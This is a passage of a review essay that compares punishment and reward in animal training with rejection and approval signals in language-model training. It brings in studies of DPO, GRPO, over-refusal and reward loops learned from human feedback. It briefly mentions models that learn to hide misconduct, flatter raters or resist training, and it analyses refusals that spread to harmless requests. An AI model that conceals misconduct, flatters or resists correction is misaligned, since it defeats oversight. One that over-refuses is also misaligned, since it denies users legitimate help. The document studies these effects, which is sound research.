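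Rejecting a wrong answer helps when the model is already fairly likely to give a good alternative. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, and training eliminates that answer and divides its probability among the others in proportion to their original probabilities. Every other answer becomes 2.5 times as likely. A right answer that began at 30% rises to 75%, but one that began at 0.1% rises only to 0.25%, and nearly all the freed probability goes to other wrong answers. Approval can do more for a rare right answer, because the model needs to produce it only once for training to raise its probability directly.

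Rejected-only training also kept entropy high on the logic puzzles, but this didn't help, because varied attempts are useful only if some of them are right.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that builds this condition into training. The researchers worked with automatic checks that miss many errors, such as a short list of tests for a computer program, so they never treated a passing answer as approved. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and weighted each rejection by the share that passed. For example, if four passed, each rejection got a weight of 0.25. If none passed, they skipped the prompt, because nothing suggested that the probability taken from the rejected answers would move to better ones.

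On programming-contest problems, weighted rejected-only training raised Qwen3-4B's Pass@512 from 51% to 67%, while GRPO lowered it to 49%. Rejected-only training without the weighting did worse. But GRPO raised Pass@1 from 25% to 37%, and the weighted rejected-only method reached only 27%, so a user who asks once would be much better off with GRPO. The comparison at large k is also slightly biased against approval-based training in general, because GRPO was reinforcing some wrong programs that had passed the tests.

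On prompts where every attempt fails, penalties also do little to correct confident mistakes. The gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its output, which leaves these mistakes largely intact, as it does sound algebra. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) points out that if the model wrote a wrong solution with near certainty, the gradient almost vanishes, and a penalty of any size barely changes the model.

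One result in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) seems to contradict the pattern. The paper describes models trained on medical exam questions with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The rejected answers were wrong options picked at random. Compared with imitating correct answers, DPO raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the weakest prior knowledge, from 57% to 64%, but lowered Phi-3-mini's by 8 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 14.

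The paper explains that a knowledgeable model learns very little from an arbitrary wrong answer because it would rarely have chosen that answer anyway. So training needs both a good alternative and a rejected response that is a mistake the model is likely to make. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) supports this with problems that a model always solves, where training needs some wrong solutions for contrast. Having the model write a whole wrong solution worked better than changing only the final answer of a correct one.

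### How much weight to give rejections

Most developers use both kinds of response, so they have to choose how to balance them. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of either correct or wrong responses by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. How training progressed depended mainly on the ratio between the two weights, not on their size. Heavier approval raised the training reward faster but made the responses less varied, and heavier rejection did the opposite. The best validation result came at a positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5, which gave each rejection twice the weight of an approval. They ran this test only on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the model that one-sided training harmed least.

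Decugis and colleagues found that the best balance between approval and rejection depends on the model. Their 7-billion-parameter model did well when approval had 0.3 or 0.5 times the weight of rejection, while for a 32-billion-parameter model they used 0.8. They suggest that a smaller model's correct solutions rely on a few brittle patterns, which approval would entrench. Too much rejection made a model lose useful habits from earlier training. They recommend starting with equal weights and giving failures more weight only if entropy collapses.

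They also found that higher entropy didn't come with more varied outputs and, if anything, came with less varied ones. The entropy measurements in the earlier experiments are therefore weak evidence that rejection preserves variety, and the Pass@k results are better evidence.

All of this work relies on answers that a program can mark right or wrong. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used open-ended medical questions, with Qwen3-8B and two Chinese datasets. The reward combined the response's format, its word overlap and similarity in meaning with a reference answer, and another language model's rating of the reasoning. A response counted as approved if its reward was at least the average for the four responses to the same question, and as rejected otherwise.

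Whether approved-only or rejected-only training scored higher depended on the measure. On the dataset of general medical questions, the language-model judge gave approved-only training 0.783, standard training 0.649 and rejected-only training 0.544. Rejected-only training scored higher on word overlap (0.194 against 0.147) and on similarity to the reference (0.792 against 0.688). The overlap and similarity scores measure closeness to one reference answer rather than diversity, although Zeng and colleagues take them as signs of diversity.

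On the other dataset, about urology, two separate series of runs did best when a rejection had five times the weight of an approval. The general dataset showed no such peak. Zeng and colleagues therefore made the weight on approvals proportional to the current entropy, so that approval weakens as the model becomes more certain of its answers. The improvement was small. On the urology questions, the adaptive method scored 0.330 for word overlap and rejected-only training scored 0.327, a smaller gap than the 0.011 between two reported results for standard training.

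### Which part of a response to reject

A wrong solution usually contains many good steps, and rejecting all of it penalises those steps too. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that training on several responses to the same prompt partly corrects this. If a correct and a wrong solution begin with the same sound step, the approval and the rejection partly cancel out on that step. Rejected-only training lacks this correction because it has no approvals. *FlashREINFORCE* has the same problem because it trains on a single response per prompt, and it tests a remedy that penalises only the tokens the model was least certain about.

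*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) tries to identify the tokens that matter most to the final answer. It calculates how much a small change in the numbers representing each token would change the probability of the answer the model gave. Tokens with a large effect get up to five times the normal weight of approval or rejection, and tokens with a small effect get as little as half. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

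| Where the new weights apply | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (standard training) | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Wrong solutions only | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| All solutions | 58.2% | 58.8% |

Every model in this table learned from both correct and wrong solutions, so the experiment doesn't compare approval with rejection. It suggests that knowing where a wrong solution went wrong is more useful than knowing which steps made a correct solution work. Pala and colleagues found that the high weights in wrong solutions were more concentrated in the middle of the reasoning, while the weights there were fairly even in correct solutions. They suspect the high weights in the middle of wrong solutions mark the errors.

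The effect of approval or rejection also depends on how likely the model was to produce the token. Entropy rose when Tang and colleagues strengthened the approval of unlikely tokens in correct solutions, and fell when they strengthened the rejection of tokens that were already unlikely. Approval usually narrows a model's responses because most approved tokens were already likely, but approving an unusual but correct step makes responses more varied.

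### Letting the model try again

When an animal knows it did wrong but not what to do instead, trainers show it the correct response. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience of training rats and mice, gives examples. If a puppy fails to sit, the trainer reprimands it, gently pushes its rear to the ground and rewards it for sitting. If a rat picks the wrong door, the experimenter shows it where the food was and immediately repeats the same trial.

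The essay proposes three versions for language models. After rejecting a response, the trainer could give the model the same prompt again and reward a better answer. The trainer could instead return the model to the point just before its reasoning went wrong and let it continue from there. Or the trainer could choose a better response from the model's ten most likely alternatives. The essay reports no experiments on them.

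Repeating the prompt after a rejected response might add little, because GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. Unlike a rat, which remembers the trial it has just failed, a model that tries again has no record of its rejected response unless the trainer includes it in the prompt or has updated the parameters since.

Returning to the last sound step looks more promising. The old and new solutions are identical up to that step, so any difference in their rewards must come from what follows. This would address the same problem as *GRAIL*, but someone would first have to find the mistake, which takes time and skill in a long solution.

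Choosing among the model's own alternatives fits the evidence best, because the probability taken from a bad response can then move to a good one. If all ten alternatives are bad, the trainer must supply a better answer from elsewhere. Mu and colleagues tried something like this on problems that were too hard for their model. They replaced some of its wrong solutions with correct ones from another source, but the problems remained difficult to learn. A demonstration may help less here than it does with a puppy that is physically able to sit, because the model can't yet follow the solution.

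### Methods built for human labels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards rather than human ratings. Even Zeng and colleagues' open-ended questions had reference answers and an automated judge. Two methods from 2024 were designed to learn from human judgements, and both use a fixed set of labelled responses.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learn from responses that carry a single label, good or bad, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of choice includes loss aversion. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since training began, and let z be an estimate of the policy's average drift from the starting model. Training maximises the total of these values:

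value of a good response = λ_D × S(β(r − z))

value of a bad response = λ_U × S(β(z − r))

S is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β controls how quickly it levels off. The separate weights λ_D and λ_U let developers make a bad response count for more than a good one, as loss aversion would suggest, but they are equal by default. When one label is much more common than the other, the paper advises adjusting the weights so that the good examples have about the same total influence as the bad ones, or slightly more. With that adjustment, the method could match DPO even with up to 90% of the good examples removed. But many of the labels came from splitting pairs into a winner and a loser, so a "bad" response was sometimes just the less good of the two.

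*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used only responses that people had labelled as bad. For each one, its method, D2O, has the model write several responses of its own, then trains the model to make the bad response less likely and its own responses more likely. D2O doesn't show what a model would learn from rejection alone, because it still makes some responses more likely, even though people approved none of them. KTO doesn't show this either, because it uses both approved and rejected responses.

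A third method from 2024, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains on rejections alone and was designed to make models forget specified material. Ordinary rejected-only training on a fixed dataset keeps pushing down a response's probability however unlikely it becomes, whereas NPO's push weakens as the response becomes less likely. With β at 1, the push has a strength of 1 when the response is as likely as it was in the starting model, 0.18 when it is a tenth as likely, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Xu and colleagues use this rule for the rejections in their 2026 method, but they apply it to the model's fresh answers and use automatic checks to judge them.

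## Side effects of punishment in animals and in models

Someone who accepts that punishment changes behaviour as much as reward does might still avoid it because of its side effects. The best-known version of this argument is *Coercion and Its Fallout* (1989) by Murray Sidman, a behaviour analyst who had studied punishment and avoidance in the laboratory for many years. His shorter *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion* (1993) compares coercion to a drug whose side effects can matter more than its main effect. Sidman argues that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily, makes the learner fear the punisher and the setting, teaches escape and avoidance, provokes aggression, and leads people to resist control.

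Fontes and Shahan (2021), in *Punishment and its putative fallout*, reviewed the data on all five. They consider the concerns reasonable, but found no strong evidence that these problems are inevitable, long-lasting or specific to punishment. The last point matters most here, because a side effect that reward also has is no reason to prefer reward. Sidman's 1993 article can't settle whether the problems are specific to punishment, because he deliberately leaves the experiments aside and argues from schools, prisons and families. The article also covers more than punishment, since Sidman counts negative reinforcement as coercion too. Rocha and Hunziker, in *A critical assessment of Murray Sidman's approach to coercion*, call that equation tricky.

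These side effects are not part of the technical definition of punishment. Leaf and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't include pain, fear or discomfort either. A language model can therefore undergo punishment in this sense without any of Sidman's side effects, and each side effect needs its own mechanism to occur.

### Suppression that wears off

Sidman holds that punishment stops behaviour only temporarily unless it is extremely strong. The classic evidence is that Estes's rats began pressing again once the shocks ended. But behaviour also returns after extinction. In a direct comparison, rats resumed pressing to about the same extent whether shocks or the loss of food had stopped them, both when they returned to their original chamber and after a break of about a week. Punishment had the more durable effect in one test, in which pressing earned food again and the shocks were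 off. Rats whose pressing had been extinguished relearned it faster than they had first learned it, while the punished rats took about as long as the first time. A likely reason is that the punished rats had learned to hold back while food was available.

A language model's parameters don't change between updates, so time alone can't bring a behaviour back. If training cuts the probability of a response to a prompt from 20% to 1% and then stops, it stays at 1%, and a user who sends that prompt a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting the response at least once.

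Recovery can happen if training continues without the rejections. RLHF usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose β is 0.1, and a response that starts at a probability of 20% scores 0.3 less than every alternative. Its odds fall by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability settles at 1.2%. If raters then stop marking it down and training continues, the KL penalty gradually pulls it back to 20%. The effect of approval fades too. If the same response scored 0.3 more than the alternatives, it would rise to 83%, then return to 20% once the extra reward stopped.

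Further training can also bring back a suppressed behaviour by accident. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests to refuse even more. Instead, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

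Refusals fell because of the comparisons used in training. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and training favoured a refusal over an answer. But for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so training had to reject one of them. DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected response, and it can do this while both become less likely. Other responses then gain the probability that these two lose. Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*. Refusals fell even when they trained the models only on pairs of refusals, where no comparison favoured an unsafe answer.

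The same effect appeared with single words. One test trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model chooses a word by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers that represents each word. Suppose each list has one number, for how strongly the word expresses agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To widen the lead of "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the difference between their numbers, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement. A step of size 1 then changes each word's logit by the word's own number.

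| Word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | −2 | 0.6% |
| No | 65% | −1 | 22.5% |
| Yes | 30% | +1 | 76.8% |

The update raised "No" from 13 times as likely as "Never" to 35 times, as DPO is supposed to do. Real models represent each word with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the lost probability can go to harmless alternatives. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the notable gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

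Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by choosing clearer comparisons. They measured how similar the two responses in each pair were in the model's internal representation, and trained on only the 5% of pairs that differed most, which raised refusal rates. Adding a term that makes the model imitate the preferred responses also raised them, but by less. A rater who prefers one polite refusal to another may not object to either, yet DPO treats the less preferred one as a response to make less likely.

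### Fear of the punisher and the setting

Sidman writes that "anyone who uses shock becomes a shock." He argues that anything that signals punishment becomes a punisher, so pupils come to dislike the teacher, the school and learning in general. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report laboratory evidence for the first step of this argument. They say that a signal that has preceded shocks can later suppress lever pressing by itself, if each press produces the signal.

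But fear explains less of the suppression as punishment continues. Experimenters can separate fear from learning which act brings the shock by rewarding presses on two levers and shocking presses on only one. A generally frightened rat freezes and stops pressing both levers, while a rat that has learned which act brings the shock avoids just that lever. According to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, fear is usually strongest early in training. It then fades because a rat that has stopped pressing spends time near the lever without getting shocked, while the suppression of the punished act gets stronger.

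Even temporary fear can do harm. *Behavioral and Emotional Responding to Punishment in ADHD* found that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder showed more negative facial expressions over time when a task included punishment. These children also reacted more visibly to reward, so the result may partly reflect a stronger response to any consequence.

In both animals and models, punishment can suppress behavior similar to the punished act. A rat punished for pressing one lever may also stop pressing a safe one. Because a model's responses share parameters, a penalty for one can also lower the probability of similar responses. However, a training update doesn't require a model to fear anything, and in the standard set-up the rater doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has no occasion to learn to avoid that person.

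Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this in models that learn from their own newly generated answers. For each mathematics problem, a model wrote eight answers, GRPO updated the model once, and the researchers checked whether the correct answers had become more likely before resetting it. Some correct answers barely gained and others became less likely. When the researchers removed the penalties, the gains on the worst-affected problems were often several times as large. In those problems, the wrong answers were nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. Reducing the penalty on the tokens that most held back the correct answers improved mathematics scores in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

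The spread of punishment to good behavior can be much worse in a model that uses a search engine, because the model can search well and still reach a wrong answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that by step 140 of training, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that had retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so the penalty for the wrong answer also fell on a good search.

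In a typical run, correct responses began to lose probability at about step 60, while the average reward was still rising. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update made correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions tested, and training collapsed soon afterwards. Less probable responses produce larger gradients, so each drop in probability made the next one larger. In rats, suppression usually narrows to the punished act as training continues, but here the damage to correct responses grew.

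The researchers then added a term that resists these losses. It acts only when a whole step of the response has become less likely, and only on the tokens responsible. Average scores on seven question-answering tests were 45.2% higher than with ordinary GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. Ordinary GRPO was prone to collapse in this setting, so the gains partly reflect its poor performance. PPO also penalises wrong answers but was comparatively stable on such tasks, so penalties don't necessarily cause collapse.

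Refusals can spread in a similar way. A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that share their wording, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. Suppose the log-odds of refusing (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of answering) start at −3 for every request, which is a 5% chance, and each important word can raise or lower them. Training on "How do I kill my neighbour?" raises the log-odds for that request to +3, a 95% chance. The rise of 6 divides equally between "kill" and "neighbour", so a question that shares only the word "kill" now has log-odds of 0, and the model refuses it half the time.

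Suppose the developers also train the model to answer the question about the stuck program. The weight on "kill" settles at 2 instead of 3, and the chance of refusing a new harmless question, such as how to kill mould, falls from 50% to 27%. With four different harmless examples in training, the chance falls to 12%. These examples work like the rat's safe lever, because they distinguish the word from the act that training is meant to stop.

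If a model can only answer or refuse, rejecting harmful answers has the same result as approving refusals. Refusals spread to harmless requests because those requests share a word with harmful ones, so switching from punishment to reward wouldn't prevent the spread.

### Escape and avoidance

Sidman argues that punishment can teach only escape and avoidance. His oldest example is the Code of Hammurabi, under which a physician whose patient lost an eye would lose one too. He is sure that many very ill patients went untreated because no physician would take the risk, though he offers no historical evidence. He gives similar accounts of pupils who drop out and workers who leave threatening managers.

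Animals also try to escape from situations where reward is scarce. *Avian Emotions* describes an experiment in which pigeons pecked one key for food and could peck a second key to turn off the lights in the box. The second key didn't affect how much food they got. They pecked it more when food came less often or not at all. The experimenters hadn't punished the pigeons, so escape isn't specific to punishment.

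A language model can't leave training, and in the standard set-up it has to respond to every prompt, but it can learn to favour a kind of response that rarely earns a penalty. Suppose a helpful answer earns +1, a harmful one −10 and a refusal 0. If h is the chance that an answer is harmful, answering earns (1 − h) − 10h = 1 − 11h on average. Refusing earns more whenever h is above about 9%, so the policy that earns the most reward refuses a request even when an answer has a 90% chance of being harmless. With a penalty of 1 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%.

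As with the scores for "I don't know", adding 10 to every score would remove the negative numbers but leave the threshold at 9%. Developers who want fewer refusals of this kind have to narrow the score gap between refusing and doing harm, or widen the one between refusing and helping. Contrasting examples wouldn't help, because the model refuses because of the scores and not because it confuses one request with another.

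Penalising visible signs of misconduct can also teach a model to conceal the misconduct rather than stop it.

### Aggression and resistance to control

Lewon, Houmanfar and Hayes (2019) survey animal research on aggression under aversive conditions. In their account, such conditions make the results of attacking reinforcing, so an animal in pain may attack whatever is nearby. Aggression is linked to unpleasant conditions in general, including shocks that don't depend on what the animal does.

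Reward schedules can produce aggression too, which Epstein attributes to periods when reward is unavailable. Punishment can also reduce aggression. In one experiment, shocks provoked animals to bite a hose, but biting fell almost to zero when each bite brought another shock. In Acker and O'Leary's classroom study, children became more aggressive when the teacher stopped reprimanding them.

Aggression in response to punishment has no clear counterpart in a model. A counterpart would require an unpleasant state that outlasts the penalty and some way for an attack to relieve it, but the model's next prompt contains no trace of the penalty. A model can write hostile text, but the ordinary explanation is that it learned to do so from its training text or from ratings that favoured such text.

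The last item on Sidman's list is *countercontrol*, in which people make someone's attempts to control them fail or backfire, for instance by ignoring requests. Sidman expects coercion to provoke this whenever people can't escape it. His example is campaigns to restrict aversive therapy by law, which he thinks therapists brought on themselves. But people also learn to work around reward schemes. Epstein discusses a classroom where sitting still earns tokens that are in short supply, so a pupil can leave more for himself by getting his neighbours to misbehave.

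For a model, the nearest equivalent of resistance would be giving a response because of its effect on the rater or on training. Flattering a rater to please them is an example, but the model learns this from approval. A stronger form of resistance would be responding in a way that prevents training from changing the model, which would require the model to represent that it is in training. Even then, it would have no more reason to resist punishment than approval, because approval can change its behaviour just as much.

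Sidman also warns that if a punishment works even once, its success reinforces the punisher, who will punish again. In the same way, a penalty that removes a fault from a model's test results could encourage its developers to add another penalty. They may not notice the harmless requests that the model now refuses unless they test for those too.

### Side effects of approval

In 1983 Balsam and Bondy argued that if reward and punishment have symmetrical effects, reward should also have harmful side effects. Epstein replied that symmetry implies opposite effects, so if punishment makes a learner avoid its source, reward should make the learner approach the source of the reward, and if punishment produces aggression, reward should produce affection. He attributed reward's harmful side effects to missing rewards or badly designed rules. For example, rats on a fixed-interval food schedule drink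 excessive amounts of water, and Epstein suggested that the cause may be the wait for food rather than the food itself.

This defence is a little too convenient, because it would also excuse punishment. One could blame a rat's fear of the whole chamber on a badly timed shock rather than on punishment itself. Epstein's ethical argument is stronger. He recommends reward first and punishment only as a last resort, because punishment causes discomfort and pain. That reason would apply to a language model only if the model could suffer.

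Relying on reward also has side effects. Epstein notes that when reward stops, animals respond more forcefully and more variably, become emotional, and return to previously rewarded behaviours. Psychologists have also argued since the 1970s over whether rewards reduce people's interest in activities they already enjoy. Some regard this effect as well established and others as a myth.

A model keeps a habit after approval stops unless training continues, as in the example with β. A more serious problem is that training only on approved responses narrows the range of responses the model gives. Approval also spreads through shared parameters, just as rejection does. When a solution reaches the right answer by a bad argument, approving it makes the bad argument more likely too. Removing penalties therefore doesn't guarantee a better model, even when it makes correct answers more probable. When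 Deng, Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model without penalties, its average performance was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO.

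## How people give approval and disapproval to a learner

Researchers have given people a simulated robot, car or dog to train and recorded every reward and punishment. People tend to give more approval than disapproval, sometimes reward an act before it happens, and judge the same act differently as the learner improves. These findings conflict with an assumption behind applying animal trainers' advice to RLHF, that a human rater delivers consequences much like a food dispenser, which gives the same reward for the hundredth press as for the first.

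### A lean towards approval

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Trainers could communicate with it only by dragging the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from +1 to −1. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's messages were positive.

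Most trainers already leaned towards positive messages in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so the robot's improvement alone doesn't explain the preference. In interviews, several trainers said they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that trainers may have felt bad about punishing the robot, or given up on negative messages because it didn't visibly react to them.

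Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same bias toward reward in the records of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

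Trainers also used approval to give hints, which a dispenser never does. Sophie's trainers could click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot hadn't yet done anything with the object, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that the trainers were suggesting what to pick up next. The robot's learning rule could only treat these hints as rewards for what had already happened.

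### How approval creates a loop

Suppose a trainer is teaching a simulated dog to walk along a path to a house. A step towards the house earns +1, a step back earns −0.5, and the task ends when the dog goes in. Each rating is sensible on its own, but a dog next to the door can step back and then forward again for a net gain of 0.5, and it can keep repeating this as long as it doesn't enter the house.

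Whether looping pays depends on the learner's *discount factor*, γ, which sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much. Entering the house at once is worth 1. If L is the value of looping forever, then

L = −0.5 + γ + γ²L, so L = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of looping forever |
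|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

Looping becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.82. With γ at 0, the learner counts only the immediate reward, so it compares +1 with −0.5 and enters the house. With γ at 1, no reward for entering the house is large enough to stop the looping, because the loop's total reward has no limit.

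Adding a constant to every reward changes how much the dog gains by looping, because each loop adds steps. Subtracting 1 from each reward, for example, would make a forward step worth 0 and a backward step worth −1.5, so looping would lower the dog's total reward. A bias towards approval has the opposite effect and makes looping more rewarding. By contrast, the constant cancels out when a model gives one response per prompt.

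Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, and they tested whether real trainers create it. Using the records of 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car, they built a model for each person that predicted how much that trainer would reward each action, much as RLHF developers train a reward model. They then trained a new driver to maximise the predicted reward. With γ at 1, all 19 models produced drivers that failed to reach the top within the 400 steps allowed, which was the worst possible score. With γ at 0.99, 18 did. Knox and Stone watched five of the drivers with γ at 1, and each was repeating a circuit. These drivers collected more predicted reward than the short-sighted ones that did the task well, so they failed because they had learned to maximise reward. However, the original trainers had worked with a short-sighted program and might have rewarded a far-sighted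 one differently.

In a further experiment, 42 people each trained a robot to cross a small maze whose shortest route took 19 moves, using one key for reward and another for punishment. The experimenters randomly assigned each robot a discount factor (γ). Robots with higher discount factors reached the goal less often, even though their trainers could watch them and adapt. Some trainers did adapt. All ten people whose robot had a γ of 0 gave more reward than punishment, but most of those whose robot had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer wrote that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

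At a given discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those that did. Knox and Stone then looked for loops with a net positive reward in the reward model built from each trainer's feedback, and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. Half of the people who had given mostly punishment had still created a loop. The seven trainers who hadn't created one all gave less than 0.63 units of reward for every unit of punishment, whereas Sophie's trainers gave about 2.3 positive messages for every negative one.

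### Ways to break the loop

The simplest remedy is to make the learner consider only the next reward. This worked in the maze, but Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that it forces the trainer to micromanage. The learner can't work out that a move is good because of where it leads, so the trainer has to teach each move separately.

They also tried a version of the task that didn't end. When the robot reached the goal, the software put it back at the start and training continued, so reaching the goal no longer stopped it from earning approval. If the dog in the example goes back to the start of the path each time it enters the house, it can earn +1 on every step by always walking forward. With γ at 0.9, that is worth 10, compared with 2.1 for looping.

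Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment this way with 107 people. Success was now about equally common at every discount factor below 1, though highest at 0.99, and generous trainers no longer did worse. The far-sighted robots had also learned something about the goal itself. Of the 19 robots that learned the route well with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten test squares off the route. When the experimenters blocked the route, nine of the 19 found another way, but no robot with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

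This success relied on a program that could recalculate the value of all 30 squares many times between moves, which is impractical in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tested a program that mostly updated the squares near the robot. With this program, the robot first reached the goal after a median of 250 steps, compared with 70 for the full version. They suspect people's tendency to give more approval than disapproval was again responsible. The program started by valuing every square at zero, so a few early rewards made the familiar squares look better than the unexplored ones, and the robot stayed among them.

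Making every reward negative would also remove the loops, but Knox and Stone rejected this because the robot would then look for the quickest way to end the task. If each step gives a reward of −1, and a pit is three steps away while the goal is ten, the robot gets a total of −3 for falling into the pit and −10 for reaching the goal. When they added a pit to the maze, sending the robot back to the start after either outcome again worked best, as long as the program could update every square. When the pit and the goal ended the task, the program with only local updates did better than the one that updated every square, perhaps because it was worse at finding loops.

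### Feedback as a message

Trainers who keep creating reward loops may think of reward as a way to communicate, not as something for the learner to maximise. Someone who praises a dog for heading towards the house may mean "that's right" and expect the dog to work out the rest. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this idea with about 740 online participants in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

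A learner that reads a reward as "that was correct" and one that wants more reward will both repeat a rewarded choice, so an experiment with a single choice can't distinguish them. The experimenters therefore used a task with several steps. On a grid of nine squares, a virtual dog had to follow a path to a house in the far corner and stay out of a four-square garden.

In the first set of experiments, 39 people watched 24 dogs take one step each. They responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Thirty-six of them gave a net reward for at least one loop, even by their own account of what a dog would like. For example, 32 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get three lots of praise. Among 80 more people, such loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 who used only physical consequences and 35 of the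 40 who used only words, so mixing the two wasn't the reason.

Fifteen of the 39 people roughly marked each step as right or wrong, but 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these 16 may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

The next experiments tested whether people stop rewarding steps that the dog has already learned. A single dog improved over several simulated days, following a script that the feedback did not affect. After two perfect days, the dog walked in a loop through the garden. The 37 trainers gave the loop an average total of +0.67, on a scale where treats counted as +1. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop, and their average of +0.19 was not reliably different from zero. People reduce their rewards for a learned behaviour, but slowly. The second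 group was still rewarding the steps along the path.

In the last set, the dogs actually learned from the feedback. Each of 540 people trained one of six learning programs. Four maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about what the trainer wanted. Those two started with a list of possible target behaviours and, after each response from the trainer, used Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the behaviours consistent with that response.

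People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but were much more successful at teaching the evidence-based ones to go into the house. The reward-maximising dogs often stayed outside, going back and forth to collect praise. Their trainers had ten simulated days to respond but didn't reduce the rewards for intermediate steps any more than the other trainers did. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom and the consequences were praise and scolding.

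A simulated trainer taught all six reward-maximising programs the task by rewarding them only for going into the house and punishing them for entering the garden or walking backwards. In the human experiments, programs that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task less well, because they were also better at exploiting the loops.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment mainly as signals. Alternatively, people may not foresee the reward loops, or know which reward to withdraw when a loop appears. In either case, it would be a mistake to treat their feedback as a quantity to maximise.

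*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that human learners also treat feedback as information. For example, a writer whose mentor praises short, clear sentences keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading, because the praise conveyed that such sentences are good. A rat, by contrast, eventually stops pressing a lever once presses are no longer rewarded. Punishment can also carry a message. In experiments reported in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), people expected a harmless punishment that sent a message to work as well as a harmful one, though this doesn't show how well either works.

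### Praise that depends on the learner's skill

The feedback people give can also depend on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The researchers told each person that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog avoided it by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

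For the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the roundabout route. The table gives people's ratings of the first step of that route, from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
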